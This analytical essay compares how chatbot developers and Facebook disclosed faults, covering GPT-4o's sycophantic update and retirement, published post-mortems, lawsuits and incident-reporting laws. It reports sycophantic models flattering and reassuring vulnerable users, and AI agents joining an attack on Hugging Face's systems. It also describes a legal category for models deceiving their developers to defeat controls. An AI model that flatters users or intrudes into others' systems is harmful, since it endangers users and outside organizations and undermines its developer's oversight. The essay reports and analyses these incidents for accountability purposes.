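Users sometimes want the version that the owner is trying to remove. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a notice period, and users' old GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5, as Willison pointed out. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Altman promised on August 8 to bring the model back for subscribers, and by August 12 it was available by default to all paying users.

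OpenAI took about five days each to undo the sycophantic update in April and the withdrawal of GPT-4o in August. The first reversal made ChatGPT less sycophantic, but the second brought back the OpenAI model that scored highest for sycophancy. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o only partly to reduce flattery, and losing the model suddenly could hurt people who relied on it. Still, both reversals followed complaints, so their speed is better evidence that OpenAI responds to its users than that it can hold a chatbot to a standard they dislike.

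Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if the company removed GPT-4o again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. OpenAI announced the second removal on January 29, 2026, and carried it out 15 days later. OpenAI (2026) explained that subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company said it had since given GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day.

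That figure understates users' attachment to the model, because only paying users had access to it. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold.

Even after the removal, business customers could use GPT-4o in custom chatbots until April 3, and outside programmers kept access to it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 soon had to switch again, because OpenAI retired that model on March 11.

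The comparison with Facebook depends heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's five days cover only one especially sycophantic update. After the rollback, the model was still sycophantic, though less so, and it stayed available for another 290 days, apart from the interruption in August. The 4½ years in Facebook's row cover a general tendency of its ranking, so the 290 days are the fairer comparison. They are still much shorter, and by August OpenAI had made a less sycophantic model the default.

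A developer can't recall an open-weight model. Once it has published the network's parameters, people can keep copies, alter them and build other products on them. The developer can release a corrected version, but each user decides whether to adopt it. People who liked GPT-4o would have welcomed that choice, but it is much less attractive when users enjoy a fault that harms other people.

Restoring a feed's old ranking does not make X users unfollow the activists they began to follow under the algorithm. It also does not bring back a publisher's lost readers or make a political party return to writing friendlier posts. There is little evidence on how long such effects last, but Facebook could not have removed them just by restoring its 2017 weights.

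Chatbots also increasingly have lasting effects, because agents act on files and other people's systems. When OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems in 2026, replacing the model could not have undone the intrusion. Ordinary faults can also have lasting effects. On April 23, 2026, Anthropic reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers, some of whom had probably used up theirs faster because of the deleted-reasoning bug. But any mistakes Claude had made in their code during those weeks stayed there until someone found them.

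## Voluntary post-mortems compared with leaks and lawsuits

The public knows how quickly chatbot developers found and fixed faults mostly from the developers' own accounts, whereas it knows about Facebook's feed mostly from documents the company meant to keep private. A developer that explains a fault within days may be more open than Facebook was, or it may just have learned to publish its own version first. Later reporting and court filings about GPT-4o provide a check on one of these accounts.

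### How outsiders learned about feeds

The Wall Street Journal began its series on Facebook's internal research in September 2021, three years and eight months after the 2018 ranking change. CJR's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) points out that the newspaper did not at first explain how it obtained the documents. Frances Haugen identified herself as the source on October 3 and testified before the Senate two days later.

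The series covered much more than ranking. Facebook had exempted close to six million prominent users from its normal rules, although an internal report referred to "a select few members." In the company's own research, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. These self-reports are weak evidence of Instagram's effects, but Facebook had this research and the public did not. Instagram's head of public policy stood by the research but objected that the Journal had presented it too negatively.

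The information Facebook chose to share was not always reliable. In the same month, according to CJR, it admitted that data it had given to social scientists had accidentally left out about half of its US users. Its private explanations may also have differed from its public ones. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that in talking to Republicans, Facebook executives had described the 2018 change as a way to counter misinformation. In public, Facebook had talked about friends and family. Parscale had a grievance against the company, and this is his recollection of one meeting.

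Lawsuits later made more documents public. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their apps since childhood. Duffy (2026) reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that jurors decided both companies had known their designs were dangerous and had failed to warn users. The jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes the verdict as the first to treat social media apps as defective products.

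The plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury an internal Meta document about winning over teenagers by attracting them as "tweens." According to a second document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13 (The Free Press Journal, *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

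New Mexico accused Meta of concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation, and a jury imposed a $375 million penalty in March. In August the judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to change its platforms, according to Boston 25 News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*.

These verdicts support the first premise of the owners' choice argument, that feed owners knew about harm and let it continue. They provide less evidence about foresight. The Los Angeles case concerned autoplay and constant notifications as well as recommendations, and the jury did not have to decide whether Meta could predict the effects of a ranking change.

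A lawsuit also stops producing information when the defendant settles. Snap and TikTok settled with the Los Angeles plaintiff before trial, and The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* describes the terms as confidential. A federal trial of four states' claims against Meta began in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026. According to Engadget's *Legal experts say Meta's settlement puts YouTube, TikTok and Snap on notice*, Meta settled the day after lawyers asked Adam Mosseri about his team's efforts to limit his access to data on teenagers' safety. Zuckerberg had been expected to testify but did not.

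*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the settlement at up to $17.1 billion, though other reports put it at up to $18 billion. Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is $1.71 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta denies wrongdoing, and the judge had not yet approved the deal when Fortune (2026) described it. Under the agreement, an independent auditor will assess how Meta carries out the new safety measures and how well they work, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

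### Required reports and published code

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to disclose information even when there has been no leak or lawsuit. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, including risks from their recommender systems. They must also assess new features before launch if those are likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Each year they must undergo an independent audit, and they must publish the reports with confidential material removed and give approved researchers access to data.

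A company making a change like Facebook's in 2018 would now probably have to assess it in advance. But the company would write the assessment itself, and the law does not require it to publish its ranking experiments or the memos in which staff disagree. Researchers' access to data has also been difficult to enforce. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

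By then X had voluntarily published its ranking code, which no other large platform had done. Twitter's 2023 release showed how the system found and scored posts, but it left out the trained models and the user data, so outsiders could not run the system to see what it would recommend. X's January 2026 release described the newer Grok-based ranking system and listed the actions it predicts, but left out the numerical weights, which had been among the most informative parts of the 2023 release.

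Code can show what a platform counts but not how that affects people. Twitter's code was already public when Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment in the summer of 2023, but they still had to pay thousands of people to take part.

Publishing a chatbot's system prompt is more useful to outsiders than publishing the code for a recommender's feed, provided that they can also use the model. The New York Times could test Grok's old prompts by giving them back to Grok, but nobody could test the code for Twitter's feed in a similar way.

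### Five post-mortems side by side

The table compares five accounts that chatbot developers published after a fault.

| | GPT-4o, May 2025 | Grok, July 2025 | Claude, September 2025 | Claude Code, April 2026 | Goblins, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | By day | By hour | By day | By day | By month |
| Cause | Several training changes together (early assessment) | Three lines of old instructions | Three bugs | Three changes, one with a bug | A reward, then reuse of the model's answers |
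| Numbers affected | None | None | Shares of requests and users | None | Shares of responses |
| Overruled warnings | Yes | None mentioned | None mentioned | Tests had shown a small loss | None; early signs seemed minor |
| Commercial motive | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned | Shorter waits and lower costs for users | None mentioned |
| Follow-up | New tests and launch rules | More monitoring and checks | Better tests and debugging tools | Gradual rollouts; tests of every prompt edit | Reward removed, data filtered |
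| Possible outside check | Users' saved chats | Published prompts, though incomplete | Little beyond users' complaints | Users' session files | A command that removes OpenAI's fix |

All five post-mortems name a cause and promise or report repairs. None of the feed owners' public statements about the 2018 ranking change disclosed nearly as much. The post-mortems are weakest on how many people were affected and on the commercial reasons for the changes they describe.

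OpenAI calculated what share of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from one personality, but it gave no figure for how often the April 2025 update flattered people or how many people received harmful advice. It had an excuse at first, because it had no launch test for sycophancy. Once it had built one, it could have graded a sample of conversations from those five days.

The goblin account is also unusually easy to check. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction to avoid goblins, so programmers could see how GPT-5.5 behaved without it. They could confirm that the model had the habit, but not OpenAI's explanation of how it arose in training.

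Anthropic was the only developer to describe its motives in any detail. It said it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning because long waits had made the program appear frozen and because users were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Less reasoning also takes less computing, which saves Anthropic money when a customer pays a fixed subscription. The company did not discuss this saving. That doesn't prove cost was the reason, since the waits were a real problem, but a reader can't tell how much each consideration mattered.

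In the same post, Anthropic wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." But it had chosen a default setting that gave slightly less intelligent results in its own tests. The claim is compatible with that choice if "models" means only the trained networks, not the product settings around them, but someone paying for Claude Code experiences both together.

OpenAI's account of the sycophancy update is the only one of the five in which the company admits to overruling staff, so it looks like the most candid. Reporters have also examined it more closely than the others.

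### What employees later said about GPT-4o

In November 2025, seven months after the update, The New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The article confirms the main events in OpenAI's post-mortem: the dates, the good A/B results, the testers' unease and the excessive weight on answers that users liked. It also reports several things that OpenAI had left out or described more mildly.

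| Subject | OpenAI, May 2025 | Employees' accounts, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' warning | The model "felt" slightly off; nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | Staff had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version | They were also more likely to come back every day |
| Restored version | "More balanced responses" | Also sycophantic, but better at math, science and coding than earlier ones |
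| Earlier signs | Discussions of the risk "for a while" | In March, executives received puzzling emails from users who felt uniquely understood by ChatGPT |

The most serious discrepancy is in the first row. OpenAI described a vague feeling among testers, which a manager could reasonably have weighed against good test results. But three employees described a specific warning, from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, about the fault that users would notice within hours. OpenAI may not have counted the Slack channel as "hands-on testing". The employees may also remember their warning as clearer than it was because it proved correct. The Slack messages presumably still exist and would settle the matter.

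A warning about a specific fault deserves more weight than one that expresses only general unease, because managers could have tested for the fault in an afternoon by asking the model about some bad business plans. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The second row is relevant to the dispute about OpenAI's motives. By April 2025, the share of users returning each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, and he said that tracking such figures had been controversial when he introduced it in 2023. So the people who approved this launch may have been watching retention even if, as Nathan Lambert's sources told him, those who train models were not.

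OpenAI mentioned in its explanation that it looks at "usage patterns" in A/B tests, but it did not disclose that the rejected warning concerned a version that brought people back more often. It withdrew that version within days. If its managers had cared only about daily use, they would have had a reason to keep it and wait for the mockery to pass.

OpenAI replaced the April update, which it called HH internally, with the late-March version, GG. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost the improvements in math, science and coding. Readers of the post-mortem would learn that OpenAI had removed a sycophantic model, but not that it had knowingly replaced it with another.

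The conflict between safety and use continued after the release of GPT-5. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange," telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This shows that managers had begun to see the repair as bad for business. Under the owners' choice argument, this is when their commitment to the repair would weaken. The growth goal is not evidence of a plan to bring sycophancy back, since a company can attract users without flattering them.

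### What the lawsuits add

The best-known suit against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with GPT-4o. His parents sued in August. Raine died two weeks before the April update that OpenAI's post-mortem covers, so he never used that version. If his parents' allegations are right, GPT-4o was dangerous even without the update, and the post-mortem's five-day timeline leaves out most of the danger.

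The family's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline. Fortune (2025) reports that those systems had identified 377 messages in the conversations as self-harm content. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Both accounts can be accurate if software labeled the messages automatically and nobody had the job of reading the labels. OpenAI would then have failed to detect his decline despite already having the data it needed, much as Facebook's surveys recorded users' dissatisfaction in 2018 long before the company acted on it.

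In October 2025 the Raine family changed its theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. To win, their lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew the risks and disregarded them (TIME, 2025). They allege that OpenAI twice relaxed its restrictions on conversations about suicide and self-harm before Raine's death (Dupré, *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen's Death*). Their evidence includes successive versions of the behavior guidelines now called the Model Spec, which they are using to argue that the standard itself became worse.

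OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm to misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other causes, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky. Some of the harm, she said, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She was referring to debates that began in 2020, when vulnerable people were becoming attached to a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. Her account shows that staff foresaw this general kind of harm, but not that anyone predicted what a particular update would do.

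The original complaint also alleged that Altman had moved up GPT-4o's May 2024 launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible," as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025). Florida, which sued in June 2026, alleges that OpenAI replaced months of testing with one week and that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state also quotes OpenAI's preparedness team as admitting that the process was "squeezed."

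Many other suits repeat these claims. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* counted at least 18 in a coordinated California proceeding by June 2026. Eight more states sued on October 14, using the same lawyers and complaints with large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Complaints that rely on the same few documents and interviews do not each add separate evidence that testing was rushed.

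The eight states treat some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Bernard and Hendrix compare this with the claims against social media companies. The known facts about the April update are consistent with OpenAI training on users' approval, seeing more people return and accepting the result too readily. They do not establish the intent the states allege, though a court might still find the company's conduct negligent.

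Complaints present only the evidence one side has selected, and the GPT-4o cases are at a much earlier stage than those against Meta. A San Francisco judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated cases only in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). If these cases reach trial, jurors may see the Slack messages and launch approvals that outsiders now know about only from employees' recollections.

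Some suits concern events long after the rollback. In October 2026 the parents of a Seattle woman with epilepsy alleged that GPT-4o gave her dangerous advice about her medication in January 2026. She died on or about February 12, one day before OpenAI removed the model from the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognizing situations that may need urgent attention. No court has ruled on the claims, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. The parents also allege that the chatbot sometimes reassured her when she described worrying symptoms, which could reflect sycophancy, but bad medical advice can have other causes.

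### Incidents that affected other organizations

When an AI agent enters another organization's systems, the victim depends more on the developer to come forward than a user does when a chatbot flatters them. The organization may not know who was responsible, while the user at least has a record of the conversation.

The public first learned of the attack on Hugging Face's systems from Hugging Face itself, which disclosed it on July 16, 2026. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI published that report on August 26, alongside separate ones by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

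This disclosure was better than any of the five post-mortems in that it included a count of the agents involved and people outside the company investigated what had happened. Hugging Face also had its own records, which OpenAI could not edit. Nobody outside OpenAI has had comparable access to the A/B results and launch discussions behind the GPT-4o update.

Other agent incidents came out less promptly. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about one involving a Medicare portal, and Google confirmed another only after a newspaper had reported it. In both cases, people who might have needed to protect themselves had to wait to learn about it. A delay can be reasonable while engineers establish what happened, but that justifies postponing a public explanation more than a private warning to the affected organization.

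### Why companies explain some faults and stay silent about others

Suppose that explaining a fault earns a company some trust, worth B, but adds L to its expected legal costs. If it says nothing, outsiders discover the fault with probability q, and the company then loses a further C for having hidden it. Publishing is the better choice if

B + qC > L

If B is 1, C is 10 and L is 4, the company should publish whenever q, the chance of discovery, is above 30%. That chance is close to 100% for absurd flattery or a Nazi persona, which users were already posting online. It may be very low for a slow increase in emotional dependence, or for a feed that makes political parties more hostile. The same managers, with the same attitude to honesty, would therefore publish a post-mortem on the first kind of fault and keep quiet about the second.

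Developers have more reason to explain their faults when they have paying customers and competitors. Programmers who think Claude Code has become worse can cancel their subscriptions and switch to another company's tool, and many can document the decline. Anthropic said users' reports and reproducible examples allowed it to find its three faults, and it opened an account on X to explain product decisions. Facebook's users could not easily take their friends to a rival, and its paying customers were advertisers, who did not directly experience how its ranking affected Polish politics.

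Lawsuits make voluntary post-mortems riskier for developers. The states cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face in their complaints, and Iowa brought a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. A lawyer who reads those complaints might advise OpenAI to write shorter reports. OpenAI's planned share offering gives it a reason to avoid alarming investors, but US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose material risks, and punishes misleading statements.

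So far, the lawsuits have not stopped OpenAI from disclosing problems. Two months after the Raines sued, it published an estimate that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 of 800 million, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. It also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. Outsiders could hardly have produced these numbers, so the simple calculation above does not explain everything OpenAI discloses. But the subject was already in the news, which made further disclosure less risky, and OpenAI could present the figures alongside a newer, safer model.

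Admissions about managers' decisions are rarer. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that launching the update had been "the wrong call," but the episode still looked mainly embarrassing then, and the company had not yet faced a wrongful-death suit over GPT-4o. In its goblin post, OpenAI described training in much more detail but wrote almost nothing about who decided what. One comparison can't show that legal advice made the difference, since nobody seems to have overruled a warning in the goblin case.

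### What reporting laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

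- tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

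The April 2025 update would not have qualified. OpenAI never lost control of GPT-4o in the ordinary sense, since it could withdraw the model at any time, and the model did not deceive OpenAI about its monitoring. Even a death that followed months of sycophantic conversation would be hard to fit into any of the four categories. The law also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it probably would not cover a tester who reported that a new model flattered people too much.

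The agent incidents fit the law's duty to report more closely, but they don't automatically trigger it. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, and the law sets high thresholds for death, injury and damage, so a serious intrusion might not have to be reported.

The EU's AI Act is broader. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. These include incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or to serious harm to someone's health. The accompanying code of practice sets a deadline of 10 days for a first report of a death and 15 days for a first report of serious harm to physical or mental health.

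A sycophantic update would still not be reportable in itself. If a developer learned that the flattery had contributed to a user's death or psychiatric emergency, it would have to report that, but someone would first have to notice the connection. The Times found nearly 50 mental health crises that occurred during conversations with ChatGPT. Many might have qualified under the European definition, depending on their severity and whether the chatbot had contributed. Neither law applied in early 2025, when OpenAI was not looking for signs of distress and would have had trouble finding these cases.

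Reports under both laws go to officials, and the public may never see them. California exempts them from public records requests and will publish only anonymized summaries, beginning in 2027. This could encourage companies to report more candidly, because private plaintiffs would find the reports harder to use. But outsiders would still rely on post-mortems, employees and court cases for most details.

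A rule aimed at behavior shifts would need a trigger that companies can recognize before anyone proves an injury. Regulators could require a report whenever a widely used model's behavior leads its developer to withdraw it or make an emergency change to its prompt. That would have covered GPT-4o in April 2025 and both of Grok's public failures that spring and summer. It would have missed the GG version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI kept it, just as a similar rule for feeds would have missed Facebook's 2018 ranking. To catch faults that companies leave in place, regulators would have to require regular measurements of a fixed list of behaviors.
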